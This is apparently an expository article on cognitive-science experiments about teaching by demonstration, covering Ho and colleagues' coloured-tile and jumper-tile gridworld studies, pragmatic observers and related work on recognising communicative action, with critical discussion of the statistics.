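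Repeating a colour becomes more useful later. A second orange step adds nearly three times as much after the teacher has visited all three colours as it does straight after the first orange step. The observer has to be right about every colour, so removing the remaining doubt about one matters more once he is fairly sure of the others.

The model also shows when a detour is worth the delay. Suppose the teacher has just made her first orange step and can enter the goal on her fourth move from there, or step onto purple next and enter the goal on the sixth. With γ at 0.95, the delay reduces the goal's discounted value by 0.84 points. At κ = 10, which Ho and colleagues used in their 2021 simulations, the purple step is worth 1.39 points, so the detour is worthwhile if the other moves give the observer no information. A second orange step would be worth only 0.32 points and would not justify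 the same delay. If κ were below about 6, the teacher would go straight to the goal in both cases.

The teacher now loses points in two ways for stepping on a dangerous tile. If orange is dangerous, a step on it loses 2 points and also lowers the observer's belief in the true reward from 0.125 to 0.042, which at κ = 10 subtracts another 0.83 points. This double penalty corrects the 2016 equation's odd prediction that teachers step on dangerous tiles more often than doers.

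The model predicts more repetition when the teacher expects a single step to be less informative. In the 2018 simulations, the observer assumed that the doer was very sloppy, with a softmax temperature of 3.0. Such a player is only about twice as likely to choose a safe tile as an otherwise equal one that loses 2 points, so a single step is weak evidence and the teacher has to repeat herself. The simulated doers had a temperature of 0.08 and would almost never choose the dangerous tile. Ho and colleagues picked these values to make the simulated paths look like the participants' paths. The resemblance shows that the model can produce long, repetitive demonstrations, but it is not an independent test of the model.

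### Are teachers merely careless?

In all three papers, the researchers tested whether an erratic doer could account for the Show paths.

In 2016, the researchers searched for the settings that gave each model the highest median likelihood across participants, separately for each board and group. The doing model fitted the Do paths better, and the teaching model fitted the Show paths better, even though the doing model could be made as random as necessary.

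The fitted values of λ, which measures randomness in the doing model, also suggest that the Show group's detours were not due to general carelessness, which should have raised λ on all eight boards. In the Do group, λ was 0.02 on seven boards and 0.04 on the eighth. In the Show group, it rose to between 0.08 and 0.30 on the four boards where purple was safe, but stayed at 0.02 on the four where purple was dangerous. Even a player with a λ of 0.30 is careful, and would choose a tile that loses 2 points over an otherwise equal safe one about once in 800 times.

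The 2016 comparison is still rather crude. The teaching model has four adjustable settings and the doing model has one, and Ho and colleagues report no correction for this difference. The best value of α in the Show group was 1 on five boards but 5, 10 and 20 on the others, which suggests that the data did not determine it precisely.

The 2018 model allows a better test because it includes the doer as a special case. If the observer expects completely random moves, nothing the teacher does will change the observer's beliefs, so the belief term stays at zero and the teacher plays exactly like a doer. Ho and colleagues fitted both versions to the paths and compared them with a likelihood-ratio test, which assesses whether the full model fits the data better than would be expected from its extra parameters alone.

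The test rejected the doer for seven of the eight reward functions in the Show group, but for only one in the Do group. Eight tests at the 5% level have roughly a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false rejection, so the single rejection in the Do group is unremarkable.

For the 2021 paper, the researchers fitted the models to all eight of a participant's paths together. The likelihood-ratio statistic was 391.60 for the Show group (p < 10⁻³⁹) and 100.78 for the Do group (p = .15), with 87 degrees of freedom for each group, or three per participant. The paper's supplement gives four per participant, which seems right because the discount factor in the observer's model also has no effect when the observer expects random moves. With four, the Show result is still highly significant and the Do group's p-value rises to about .84, which if anything makes the conclusion clearer.

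The statistic averaged 13.50 per person in the Show group and 3.47 in the Do group. Extra flexibility alone should produce about 3 or 4. Ho and colleagues also randomly reassigned the participants to the two groups 10,000 times, and the difference between the averages was never larger than the real one. This permutation test is the most convincing comparison because it does not depend on knowing the right number of degrees of freedom. Any advantage the full model gets merely from having more parameters should appear in both groups.

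The fitted strength of the communicative goal, κ, averaged 5.31 in the Show group and 2.55 in the Do group. The difference was significant (p < .05), but the standard errors of 1.35 and 0.74 are large. By the formula above, a complete lesson would be worth at most 4.6 points to an average Show participant, less than half the value of the goal. Show participants' choices were only slightly noisier than those of the Do group, with an average softmax temperature of 0.22 against 0.15 and a random-move rate of 5% against 4%.

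Ho and colleagues also found that people with a higher κ tended to expect their moves to be more informative. The correlation was significant in the Show group (r = .50) but not in the Do group (r = .27), which they interpret as a link between motivation and expectation that is specific to teaching. But with 29 people in each group, the two correlations do not differ significantly, so the data hardly support that interpretation.

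### Rules that would look much the same

These results are strong evidence against the careless-doer explanation, but they are not evidence that people carry out Bayesian updates in their heads. Ho and colleagues present the model as a description of the problem that teachers solve, and explicitly leave open how people solve it.

A participant could produce most of the Show behaviour without thinking about the observer's beliefs, by following the rule "touch every safe colour on the way to the goal", perhaps touching each several times. Because her paths would not be random, the belief-directed model would probably fit them better than a model of an erratic doer would, just as it does for the real Show paths. The coloured-tile analyses do not include a rule like this, so it is unknown whether belief-directed planning would fit the Show paths better than such a rule. In their later jumper-tile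 experiment, the researchers considered a teacher who plans for an observer unable to read intentions, but that teacher also plans rather than following a simple rule.

An experimenter should be able to design boards that distinguish the two accounts. Suppose a purple tile lies on a four-move route to the goal, and avoiding it takes six extra moves. With γ at 0.95, the delay would reduce a doer's return by more than the 2 points at stake, so she would cross the tile whether purple is safe or dangerous. An observer who sees her cross it learns almost nothing about purple. A teacher following the rule would now treat purple as already shown. A belief-directed planner with a high enough κ would go on to step on another purple tile that she could easily have avoided.

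In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) use a different teaching task to test simple rules as alternatives to reasoning about what the learner knows. The learner travels down a network of points, collecting rewards, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the whole network and one path the learner took, and may reveal a single connection. The ideal teacher infers from the path which connections the learner doesn't know, and reveals the one that would help most. A much simpler rule is to reveal the connection between the two most valuable points, whether or not the learner already knows it.

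In the earlier human experiments that they summarise, people's scores formed two clusters, the higher consistent with reasoning about the learner and the lower with following a simple rule. Practice affected which method people used. Those who trained on networks where the simple rule gave the right answer relied on it more, and later did worse on networks where it failed. Those who first had to mark three connections that the learner might not know taught better, and continued to do so after the marking stopped.

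People therefore sometimes reason about the learner and sometimes use a shortcut, and a single average can hide this mixture. The Show group's likelihood-ratio statistics also varied widely between people (mean 13.50, standard deviation 8.78), which might reflect a similar mixture but might equally reflect differences in path length. A fixed rule should also be easier to use on the coloured tiles than on the network, because the grid teacher can assume that her partner knows nothing about any of the colours, while the network teacher has to work out what a particular learner is missing.

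The same doubt applies to a more recent gridworld experiment. Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, asked 60 people to place identical-looking keys on trays so that another player could tell which door each one opened. A model that balances informativeness against walking distance correlated at 0.954 with people's average placements, compared with 0.316 for a model based only on distance. But the distance-only model leaves out communication altogether, and the comparison did not include a simple communicative rule such as "put the key closer to its own door than to any other". In one layout where the full model failed, some participants behaved like the distance-only model, which again suggests that not everybody used the same method.

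Two teachers can also fit the same model well but reach their choices in different ways. Harootonian and colleagues gave the network task to large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. The ideal-teacher model best described most of these programs' choices. When the programs had to mark the connections that the learner might not know, they marked sensible ones but, unlike the human participants, did not reliably teach better afterwards.

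Brain imaging provides evidence about how teachers think that does not depend on comparing their choices. In *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners’ beliefs*, Vélez, Chen and colleagues scanned 28 people while they selected examples to teach learners the answers to abstract multiple-choice questions. They found that teachers represented learners' beliefs using mentalizing regions, the parts of the brain that people use to think about other minds. This makes it more plausible that human teachers keep track of what a learner believes, at least when they choose examples. The study did not test whether they also do so while steering a marker around a grid.

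### What such planning would cost

Planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation. Even if the program rounded each of the eight probabilities to the nearest tenth, there would be 19,448 possible beliefs for every tile on the board. Ho and colleagues therefore keep only the beliefs that a game is likely to produce, and replace each new belief with the nearest one they have kept. They acknowledge that planning and reasoning about another person's reasoning are both demanding, and leave that difficulty to future work. They suggest that people may use the same shortcuts as in ordinary planning, such as grouping several moves into one larger action or treating similar situations as the same.

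"Touch every safe colour" could be a shortcut of this kind. In the invented example, one step on each colour achieves 52% of the largest possible rise in the observer's belief, and two steps achieve 87%. The rule gives most of the benefit of belief-directed planning with hardly any of the work, so a sensible planner who disliked mental effort might well adopt it on a board like this.

Later work adds mental effort to the explanation. Harootonian, Niv and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching*, conclude that people adapt how they process information to avoid mental effort in social interactions. *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* (2025), the full account of the human network experiments, describes reasoning about the learner as highly effective but demanding, and simple rules as an easier alternative.

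*The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching* (2026), published in *Evolutionary Anthropology*, argues that traditional explanations confuse the function of teaching, which is to promote learning in others, with the mechanism that achieves it. It notes that some non-human animals teach by following simple rules. On this view, the coloured-tile results could be right about what the detours are for and still leave open how people come to make them.

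Response times and a distracting second task could help show whether people plan over an observer's beliefs. If they do, they should hesitate longer before moves whose effect on those beliefs is hard to work out, and the second task should make their demonstrations less informative. Both effects should be much weaker in people who only have to remember to touch every safe colour.

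## People learning from the coloured-tile demonstrations

A teacher's detours take extra key presses and are useful only if someone learns from them. In 2018, Ho and colleagues tested whether people do by showing the coloured-tile paths to new participants. They described the experiment again in 2021 as Experiment 1b.

### One path per observer

Each observer watched an animation of one of the 464 paths, without the points. The observer then said whether each of the three colours was safe or dangerous, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

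Everyone knew that the path came from a partner. Half of the observers also read that the partner knew they were watching and was "trying to show you which colors are safe and dangerous". Two people watched each path with this extra sentence and two without it, giving 1,856 observers and 5,568 judgments about colours. Observers earned 10 cents plus a bonus that started at 15 cents, rose by 5 cents for each correct answer and fell by 5 cents for each wrong one. Three correct answers earned a total of 40 cents, and guessing earned 25 cents on average.

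The researchers gave the extra sentence to half of the people watching each kind of path. Half of those watching a Do path were therefore told, falsely, that the player was teaching, and half of those watching a Show path got no hint that she was. This design separates two ways teaching might help. A Show path may contain more evidence about the colours, in which case observers should do better with it whatever they believe about the player. Observers may also learn more from the same path if they think somebody chose it for their benefit. If the researchers had compared only Show paths with the sentence and Do paths without it, they could not have distinguished these two effects.

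### Odds and percentages

Observers judged the colours more accurately after watching Show paths. In Ho and colleagues' 2021 logistic regression, the coefficient was 0.40 for a Show path (SE = 0.11, p < .001) and 0.13 for the extra sentence (SE = 0.07, p < .05). The interaction was not significant (0.09, SE = 0.14, p = .52), so there is no evidence that the sentence helped more with one kind of path than with the other.

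These coefficients are differences in log odds. Raising *e* to each of them gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a correct answer change. This is about 1.49 for a Show path and 1.14 for the extra sentence. Both papers describe the results as increases in accuracy "by 1.5 times" and "by 1.14 times", which is easy to misread because the factors apply to the odds, not to the percentage of correct answers. Odds are the number of right answers for every wrong one, so an observer who is right 70% of the time has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Multiplying these odds by 1.49 gives 3.48, which corresponds to 78% correct, whereas multiplying the 70% itself by 1.5 would give an impossible 105%.

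The same odds ratio produces different gains depending on where the observer starts:

| Accuracy to begin with | With a Show path instead of a Do path | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 63% |
| 70% | 78% | 73% |
| 80% | 86% | 82% |
| 90% | 93% | 91% |

Going from 70% to 78% correct means making about a quarter fewer mistakes. If the three answers were independent, the chance of getting all the colours right would rise from 34% to 47%, which is still less than half.

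The estimate for Show paths is fairly reliable. Its 95% confidence interval runs from an odds ratio of about 1.2 to about 1.85, so an observer starting at 70% would rise to between 74% and 81%. The result for the extra sentence is much less reliable. It barely reached significance in both analyses (Z = 1.97 in 2018 and 2.02 in 2021), and the true gain from 70% could range from almost nothing to about 5 percentage points.

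Accuracy varied widely between reward functions. If it was 70% on a typical board, the standard deviation of 0.92 in log odds implies about 85% on a board one standard deviation easier and 48%, no better than guessing, on a board one standard deviation harder. The standard deviation of 0.33 between demonstrators implies a much narrower range, 63% to 76%. The reward function therefore affected accuracy more than whether the player was trying to teach it. Trying to teach still made a noticeable difference. If 0.33 describes the spread within each group, a randomly chosen Show participant would be a better teacher than a randomly chosen Do participant about four times out of five.

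Observers' confidence was 3.34 points higher after a Show path (SE = 0.93) and 3.57 points higher with the extra sentence (SE = 0.87), again without a significant interaction. Both effects are small compared with the variation between observers (SD = 14 points). The extra sentence raised confidence about as much as a Show path did, but improved accuracy only about a third as much. It apparently made people trust their conclusions more, including some that were wrong.

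### What a pragmatic observer can add

A pragmatic observer asks how likely a teacher, rather than a doer, would be to make each move. On this board, where every move leads to a certain place, the pragmatic observer's belief after a move is

$$b^{\text{prag}}_{t+1}(R) \propto P_{\text{show}}(a_t \mid s_t, b_t, R)\; b^{\text{prag}}_t(R)$$

Here *b* without a label is the belief a literal observer would hold at that moment. The pragmatic observer has to track it alongside his own belief because the teacher plans her moves around it.

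The earlier fork with the orange tile shows how much more a pragmatic observer can learn. A literal observer who saw the player cross orange was 81% confident that it was safe, but if he saw her take the white route, he was only 64% confident that orange was dangerous. Suppose a pragmatic observer expects a teacher who follows the 2016 equation with α = 5. She crosses orange 98% of the time if it is safe and about once in 400 times if it is dangerous. If he sees her cross, he is more than 99% sure that orange is safe, and if he sees her take the white route, he is 98% sure that it is dangerous. Avoidance is now almost as informative as crossing, although it was weak evidence when the player was only doing the task.

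Ho and colleagues call this "inferential amplification". The observer knows that the teacher wants him to draw a certain conclusion, and this gives him a further reason to draw it.

In the fork example, however, both observers would give the same answers. Each would call orange safe after the crossing and dangerous after the white route, differing only in how sure they were. This may be why the extra sentence did so little for accuracy. The experiment asked people to choose between "safe" and "dangerous", so stronger belief in an answer they would have given anyway would not raise their score, though it could raise their confidence, as the sentence did. Ho and colleagues plot the probability that the model observers assign to the right answer beside the proportion of people who gave it. A rise in that probability from 64% to 98% need not produce any rise in the proportion of people who answer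 correctly.

Pragmatic interpretation changes an observer's answer mainly when he infers that a colour is dangerous because the player didn't visit it. Suppose the only orange tile is so far out of the way that someone just doing the task would never visit it. A literal observer then has no evidence about orange and stays at a 50% chance that it is dangerous. If a teacher would visit a safe orange tile 80% of the time and a dangerous one never, a pragmatic observer who sees no visit will be 83% sure that orange is dangerous. But if the player was only doing the task, the missing visit is not evidence of danger, and the pragmatic observer will be wrong whenever orange is safe.

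The extra sentence should therefore have helped more with Show paths, where it was true, than with Do paths. The estimated interaction is in that direction, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.36, so the data are consistent both with no difference and with a difference nearly three times the sentence's average effect.

The small gain has other possible explanations. Some observers without the sentence may have guessed that their partner was teaching, especially when the marker went back and forth between two colours, so the sentence would have added nothing. Some who did get the sentence may have skimmed it, since the task was very short and paid only a few cents. Each observer also saw only one path and so had no chance to learn how teachers behave on this board. Asking observers at the end what their partner had been trying to do would have helped distinguish these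 explanations. In the group's later jumper-tile experiment, a similar sentence had no detectable effect on accuracy.

### Children who know they are being taught

Experiments with children show larger differences between literal and pragmatic interpretation. Ho and colleagues applied their model to three of them.

In a 2012 experiment by Butler and Markman, an adult tidying a table put a wooden block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. The adult either dropped the block and said "Oops!", placed it there on purpose without addressing the child, or said "Look, watch this" before placing it. The children then received similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds who had heard "Look, watch this" explored the blocks more and tried harder to pick up paperclips with them. The other two groups did not detectably differ, and three-year-olds did not show this pattern. In the model, a literal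 observer learns something from seeing the paperclips stick, but sees the adult's action itself as a slip in the tidying. A pragmatic observer concludes that the adult wanted to reveal something about the block.

In a 2013 study by Király, Csibra and Gergely, infants watched an adult bend down and switch on a light with her head while her hands were either free or busy holding a blanket around her. Infants copied the head action more often when her hands were free if she had first looked at them and called their names, but if she hadn't addressed them, whether her hands were free made no detectable difference. An adult who deliberately uses her head when her hands are free presumably wants the child to think that the head matters.

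In the third experiment, by Hernik and Csibra, infants watched videos in which an upturned flower pot seemed to peel a banana. They later looked longer when the same pot left a banana unpeeled, and this surprise lasted over repeated tests only if the original demonstration had been addressed to them.

These results fit the theory, but Ho and colleagues were explaining findings they already knew. The model also reproduces only the pattern of the results, not their exact size. Saying "Look, watch this" to a child both reveals an intention to teach and makes her pay attention, and she may remember the event better just because she was paying attention. To guard against this, Király and colleagues had the adult in the condition without eye contact wait until a second experimenter signalled that the infant was watching.

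Work on language also suggests that the inference depends on a perceived intention to communicate. *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* describes six experiments in which people learned the meanings of new words. Listeners drew very similar inferences from verbal and non-verbal actions, but they did not draw this inference when the speaker's movements before the word were not part of an attempt to communicate.

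### Recognising a lesson unprompted

People often have to work out whether somebody is teaching them. To see whether the coloured-tile paths make this possible, Ho and colleagues built a third model observer, in which both the rewards and the player's intention are uncertain. As it follows a path, the model updates its estimates of which colours are safe and whether the player wants to inform anybody.

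By the end of a path, this observer's belief in the true reward function was 0.23 higher for Show than for Do paths (SE = 0.03), on a scale from 0 to 1. Its belief that the player was trying to inform was only 0.09 higher (SE = 0.03). Both differences were highly significant, but the second would leave an observer quite unsure whether any single path was meant to teach. This is understandable, since on some boards, such as xxx, a teacher's path looks much like a doer's. The human observers answered questions only about the colours, so the experiment does not show how well people would recognise a teacher.

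In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge whether movement in a similar display was communicative. Participants watched seven-second videos of a dot representing an anthropologist walking around an island. She was either going about her tasks or signalling to a helicopter above, and participants knew she would be signalling in about half of the videos. They rated each path from 1 (definitely not communicating) to 7 (definitely communicating).

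The researchers scored each path by how far it departed from the shortest route:

$$r = 1 - \frac{d^{*}}{d}$$

where *d* is the distance walked and *d\** is the shortest distance between the path's two ends. A direct path scores 0. On a grid, a twelve-move path to a goal six moves away would score 0.5. Across 23 paths, this score correlated with the average rating at 0.80, and at 0.87 in a replication, with 30 participants in each. In a second study, every time the dot retraced its path, the rating rose by 1.40 points, although the total distance stayed the same. The back-and-forth movement of many Show participants is just this kind of repetition.

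Surroundings also affected the ratings. When the researchers drew lakes along both sides of a path, so that the anthropologist had to walk that way, the average fell from 4.64 to 2.99. Dangerous tiles similarly restrict the player's route on the coloured-tile board, but the observer doesn't know which tiles are dangerous. A detour around an orange tile could mean that orange is dangerous or that the player is deliberately visiting purple. Stepping back and forth between purple and blue is easier to interpret, because no danger elsewhere on the board would explain it.

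Participants might have rated strange paths as communicative because they could think of no other purpose. To check this, Royka and colleagues showed the same videos without mentioning communication, and asked people to explain what the anthropologist was doing and how hard it was to think of an explanation. The difficulty of explaining a path hardly correlated with its inefficiency in the original sample (r = 0.10). In the replication, the correlation was 0.38 with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.83, which is reliable by the researchers' own criterion, although there was no significant effect in their regression. A lack of other explanations may therefore account for part of the result.

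These participants knew that about half of the paths were signals, so they were already looking for them. A later study in the series used a less direct question. People watched a woman pause while stirring a bowl and make a hand movement, then judged whether anyone else was in the room. When the movement was ordinary, such as wiping her hands, participants in the United States answered that she was alone 75% of the time. When she made a similar movement in an odd position and repeated it three times, they answered that somebody was with her 95% of the time. Among the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon, the figures were 68% and 79%. The analysis left out 26 Tsimane' and 5 American participants who had given the same answer to every video, so these figures overstate how well the full group told the movements apart.

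An observer may also explain an odd movement without thinking of teaching. According to *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors* (2023), adults who see a movement that is inefficient for any physical goal tend to assume that the movement itself is the goal. Someone watching the marker go back and forth could conclude that the player was amusing herself. Royka and colleagues report that people return to a communicative explanation when the person moving has an audience. An observer who knows that the player is aware of him should therefore find it easier to recognise a lesson, even if nobody mentions teaching.

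Royka and colleagues treat acting on the world and communicating as alternatives, and acknowledge that this is a limitation. A Show participant does both, since she collects her points while informing her partner. In *Communicating through Acting*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined how the two combine. Thirty students watched one-second videos of everyday actions, such as twisting a puzzle cube, and rated how communicative each was. The actress made the same movement with the object in her hand, with the object lying untouched on the table, or with no object. The videos with no object were rated lowest, at 3.87 out of 7, compared with 4.23 for the object in her hand and 5.29 for the object on the table. They should have been rated highest if people saw communication wherever an action had no practical purpose.

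Participants recognised the intended action in 98% of the videos with the object in hand, 85% with it on the table and 42% with no object. Gong and colleagues conclude that an action looks most communicative when people can see both what it is for and that it is a poor way of achieving it. However, participants decided for themselves what "communicative" meant, and some may have rated how clearly the video conveyed an action, which would also favour the recognisable ones. If the conclusion is right, the best Show paths should be fairly easy to recognise as lessons, because the marker ends up on the goal, which makes the purpose of the path plain, and takes far longer than necessary to get there.

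## Jumper tiles: taking risks to show how the world works

When Ho and colleagues asked participants to teach with coloured tiles, the participants could revisit a tile as often as they liked without losing a point. In Experiment 2a of the 2021 paper, participants lost a point for every step. The lesson also changed from what tiles are worth to how certain tiles behave. Learning to use a can opener is similar, because the learner has to find out that squeezing the handles pierces the lid.

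### Strong and weak jumpers

The marker starts at the bottom centre of the board and earns 50 points for reaching the yellow goal. It loses 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile. Green "jumper" tiles have no point value, but a marker that steps off one sometimes moves two spaces, skipping the tile in between. The jumpers on a board are either all strong, moving the marker two spaces 75% of the time, or all weak, doing so 25% of the time. In the paper, a "jump" is any move that could carry the marker two spaces, whether or not it does.

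Eighty people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They first explored 16 boards without knowing whether their jumper was strong or weak, and won 50 points for identifying it correctly or lost 50 for getting it wrong. Trying a jumper on these boards always meant risking a red tile.

The researchers then told all participants which kind of jumper each board had. The 39 people in the Do group simply played. The 41 people in the Show group also read that a partner would see their moves and have to say whether the jumpers were strong or weak. They read that they would win or lose 50 points depending on the partner's answer. Everyone played the same eight boards twice, once with strong jumpers and once with weak ones.

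A right answer from the partner thus left a Show participant 100 points better off than a wrong one. Each percentage point added to the partner's chance of being right was worth one point, the same as the penalty for one step. A partner who only counts how far the marker moves would be right 75% of the time after seeing one jump, 84% after three and 90% after five. Going from one jump to three is worth about 9 points to the demonstrator, and going from three to five about 5. A short walk back to a green tile can therefore earn back the points it uses, though the gains soon shrink. Because participants were rewarded for their partner's right answers, the experiment can show that people will give up points to teach when they expect to earn them back, but not whether they would teach at a loss.

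### The price of jumping over a red tile

Suppose the marker is on a green tile with a red tile directly ahead and a white tile beyond it. The move itself costs 1 point. If it carries the marker two spaces, the marker lands on white. If it carries it only one, the marker lands on red, loses 10 points and needs another step to reach the white tile. The expected cost of getting to the white tile is

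$$C_{\text{strong}} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}(10 + 1) = 3.75 \qquad C_{\text{weak}} = 1 + \tfrac{3}{4}(10 + 1) = 9.25$$

If taking the safe way round means losing 6 points, a player who is only doing the task should jump when the jumpers are strong and walk when they are weak. She should walk in both cases if the safe way means losing less than 3.75 points, and jump in both if it means losing more than 9.25.

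Swapping the red and white tiles makes moving forward a sign that the jumpers are weak instead of strong. With white directly ahead and red beyond it, a weak jumper will probably leave the marker safely on white, while a strong one will probably carry it onto red. Ho and colleagues designed some parts of the boards to favour strong jumpers and others to favour weak ones. They count a jump as risky if it has any chance of landing on red.

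### How a failed jump can teach

On the coloured-tile board, every move had a certain result, so an observer could learn only from the player's choices. Here he can also learn from what happens next. If *w* stands for the kind of jumper, strong or weak, a literal observer's belief after a move is

$$b_{t+1}(w) \propto P_{\text{do}}(a_t \mid s_t, w)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, w)\; b_t(w)$$

The first factor is the probability that a doer would choose this move, and the second is the probability that the move would have this result.

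This example uses the case where the safe route loses 6 points. It assumes that a doer jumps over the red tile 90% of the time if the jumpers are strong and 10% of the time if they are weak (invented figures). The table compares an observer who uses both factors with one who uses only the second. Both observers start out undecided, and the safe route has no jumpers.

| What the marker does | Belief in "strong", counting outcomes only | Belief in "strong", also reading intentions |
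|---|---|---|
| Jumps and clears the red tile | 75% | 96% |
| Jumps and lands on the red tile | 25% | 75% |
| Takes the safe route | 50% | 10% |

The two observers draw opposite conclusions from a failed jump. Landing on red is three times as likely with weak jumpers, so the observer who counts outcomes concludes that they are probably weak. The other observer reasons that a player who knew the jumpers were weak would have been unlikely to try, and this outweighs the bad result. A failed jump remains evidence for "strong" as long as a doer is more than three times as likely to attempt it with strong jumpers as with weak ones. With the settings in Ho and colleagues' simulations, a doer is up to 77 times as likely to attempt it, and at that ratio the observer would still be 96% sure after a failure that the jumpers are strong.

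A teacher can use this signal even where a doer with strong jumpers would rather walk. If the safe route loses only 3 points, jumping is a mistake with either kind of jumper, but a much smaller one with strong jumpers. A softmax doer with λ = 2 would try the jump 41% of the time with strong jumpers and 4% of the time with weak ones. An observer who sees the marker try and fail should still be 76% confident that the jumpers are strong.

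Even infants seem to learn from the risks others take. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) showed 12- to 15-month-olds an animated agent that jumped over trenches of different depths. The agent's movements were physically identical and it never fell, but the infants learned which goal it preferred from how much danger it risked to reach each one. They inferred how much the agent valued each goal, whereas the partner in the jumper game knows the goal's value and has to infer how likely the jump is to succeed. Both inferences assume that a risk makes sense only if the prize is large enough or failure is unlikely enough.

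### What kind of partner do teachers imagine?

Ho and colleagues used risky jumps to test whether teachers expect their partner to read intentions. They simulated a doer and two teachers. Both teachers were belief-directed planners, which choose moves partly for their effect on an observer's beliefs. One planned for a literal observer who uses both factors of the equation. The other planned for an observer who "can only do causal reasoning" and so learns from where the marker lands but does not infer why the player made the move.

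Both simulated teachers jumped more often than the doer, since every jump gives the observer another chance to see how the tiles behave. Only the teacher who expected the observer to read her intentions took more risky jumps. For an observer who counts outcomes, a jump over a red tile is no more informative than a jump over a white one, and with strong jumpers it lowers the score by 2.5 points more on average. An observer who reads intentions also learns a lot from the teacher's choice to take the risk. In the first two rows of the table, he leans towards "strong" whether the jump succeeds or fails, while the observer who counts outcomes is misled one time in four.

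Show participants made 0.71 more jumps per round than Do participants (SE = 0.14, p < .0001), or about 11 more over the 16 rounds. Their jumps were also more likely to be risky (β = 0.98, SE = 0.24, p < .0001), with an odds ratio of about 2.7. If one in five of the Do group's jumps had been risky, two in five of the Show group's would have been. This measure is the share of jumps that were risky, so repeating harmless jumps more often would not raise it.

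The researchers also used regression to test whether the full model helped predict risky jumps beyond what the model of a teacher who expects her partner only to count outcomes could predict. The predictors were the shares of risky jumps that the simulated teachers made on each board with each kind of jumper. Ho and colleagues conclude that the full model "uniquely predicts" how people convey what the tiles do.

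Practice could also have produced some of the risky jumps. During the 16 exploration rounds, everyone had learned that finding out about a jumper meant risking a red tile. A Show participant who wanted her partner to find out the same thing might have re-enacted her own exploration without considering what her choice of move would reveal. Point totals made re-enactment an unlikely explanation on the coloured tiles, but they can't distinguish it from deliberate signalling here, because both lead to red tiles.

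The two explanations differ in where people should take risks. Someone re-enacting her exploration has no reason to treat strong and weak jumpers differently. A teacher who expects the learner to read her intentions should jump over a nearby red tile if the jumpers are strong and move towards a more distant one if they are weak. The regression is relevant because its predictions differ between the strong and weak versions of each board. A cleaner experiment would train people on boards where they could test the jumpers safely, then see whether they still took risks when teaching.

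### An audience that was not there

The researchers again fitted a belief-directed planning model to each participant's moves and compared it with instrumental planning. In the Show group, the belief-directed model fitted far better (χ²(123) = 1328.24). The χ² averaged 32.4 per participant, compared with 13.50 for the coloured tiles.

Belief-directed planning also fitted significantly better in the Do group (χ²(117) = 174.27), which is odd because nobody had told these people that anyone was watching. The corresponding test on the coloured tiles had shown no such advantage for this group.

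The Do group's result may depend on how the researchers counted parameters. As on the coloured tiles, the test assumes three extra parameters per person, but four seems right. With four, the Do group's statistic has 156 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about .15, while the Show group's result remains highly significant. The Do group's statistic also averages 4.5 per person, close to what four superfluous parameters would produce by chance.

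Even if the improvement is real, Do participants were very unlikely to be communicating. They had just spent 16 rounds testing jumpers, and some may have kept jumping out of curiosity or for fun. The model has no term for enjoying a jump, but jumps usually inform an observer, so the belief term could improve the fit even if participants weren't trying to teach. The same could happen in the Show group. The difference between the groups is therefore better evidence of teaching than either fit alone. That difference was large, and no random regrouping in the permutation test produced a larger one.

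The fitted weight on the observer's belief, κ, averaged 5.68 in the Show group (SE = 0.78) and 1.49 in the Do group (SE = 0.33). How many points this represents depends on the model's units. In their simulations, Ho and colleagues set κ to 5 to make it "commensurate with the goal reward", which suggests that the program divided all the points by ten. If so, the average Show participant valued taking an observer from undecided to certain at about 28 points. If the program used the points as they stood, the figure is 2.8. The payment rule made it worth 50 points, so in either case people behaved as if teaching the observer was worth less than they were paid for it.

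Show participants also played much less consistently. The model attributes 18% of their moves to random choice, compared with 3% in the Do group. In the coloured-tile experiment, the two rates were almost equal. Carelessness can't explain the whole difference between the groups, because the instrumental model allowed for just as much randomness and still fitted the Show paths much worse. But nearly one move in five is random even under the full model, so people were probably also doing things that it doesn't capture. Some of them may have been following a simple rule, such as "jump a few times, then go to the goal". The extra risks may not all have been deliberate either, since a random step off a green tile next to a red one also counts as a risky jump.

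The model fits compare belief-directed planning only with a player who ignores the observer. They do not compare a teacher who expects the observer to infer her intentions with one who expects him only to count outcomes, so the evidence for distinguishing these two teachers comes from the risky jumps.

### What 320 observers learned

In Experiment 2b, Ho and colleagues showed the demonstrations to 320 new participants. Each observer watched all 16 rounds of one demonstrator and could replay the videos as often as they wished. After each round, they said whether the jumpers were strong or weak, winning 5 cents if right and losing 5 cents if wrong, and rated their confidence on a slider. Half the observers were told that the demonstrator knew they were watching and was trying to show them which kind of jumper it was. As before, this was false for those watching a Do participant.

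Observers answered more accurately after Show demonstrations than after Do demonstrations (β = 0.90, SE = 0.18, p < .0001). The paper reports a 2.31-fold increase in correctness, though a coefficient of 0.90 corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.46. At that ratio, an observer with a 70% chance of answering correctly after a Do demonstration would have about an 85% chance after a Show demonstration (95% confidence interval roughly 80% to 89%).

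This is good evidence that the demonstrations taught people something, but much weaker evidence that observers read the demonstrators' intentions, because an observer who only counted how far the marker moved would also benefit from seeing more jumps. The failed risky jumps could separate the two explanations. After a failed attempt to clear a red tile, an observer who reads intentions should tend to answer "strong", while one who counts outcomes should answer "weak". The paper reports accuracy only for all rounds combined, which doesn't settle the question, but the existing data could help.

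Confidence did not differ detectably between Show and Do demonstrations, even though accuracy did. The observers were right more often without feeling any surer.

### Why the extra sentence made no difference

Telling observers that their partner was trying to teach them had no detectable effect on their accuracy (β = −0.01, SE = 0.10, p = .90) or confidence. There was also no sign that it helped more with one kind of demonstration than the other (β = 0.08, SE = 0.21, p = .70). A similar statement had slightly improved accuracy on the coloured tiles.

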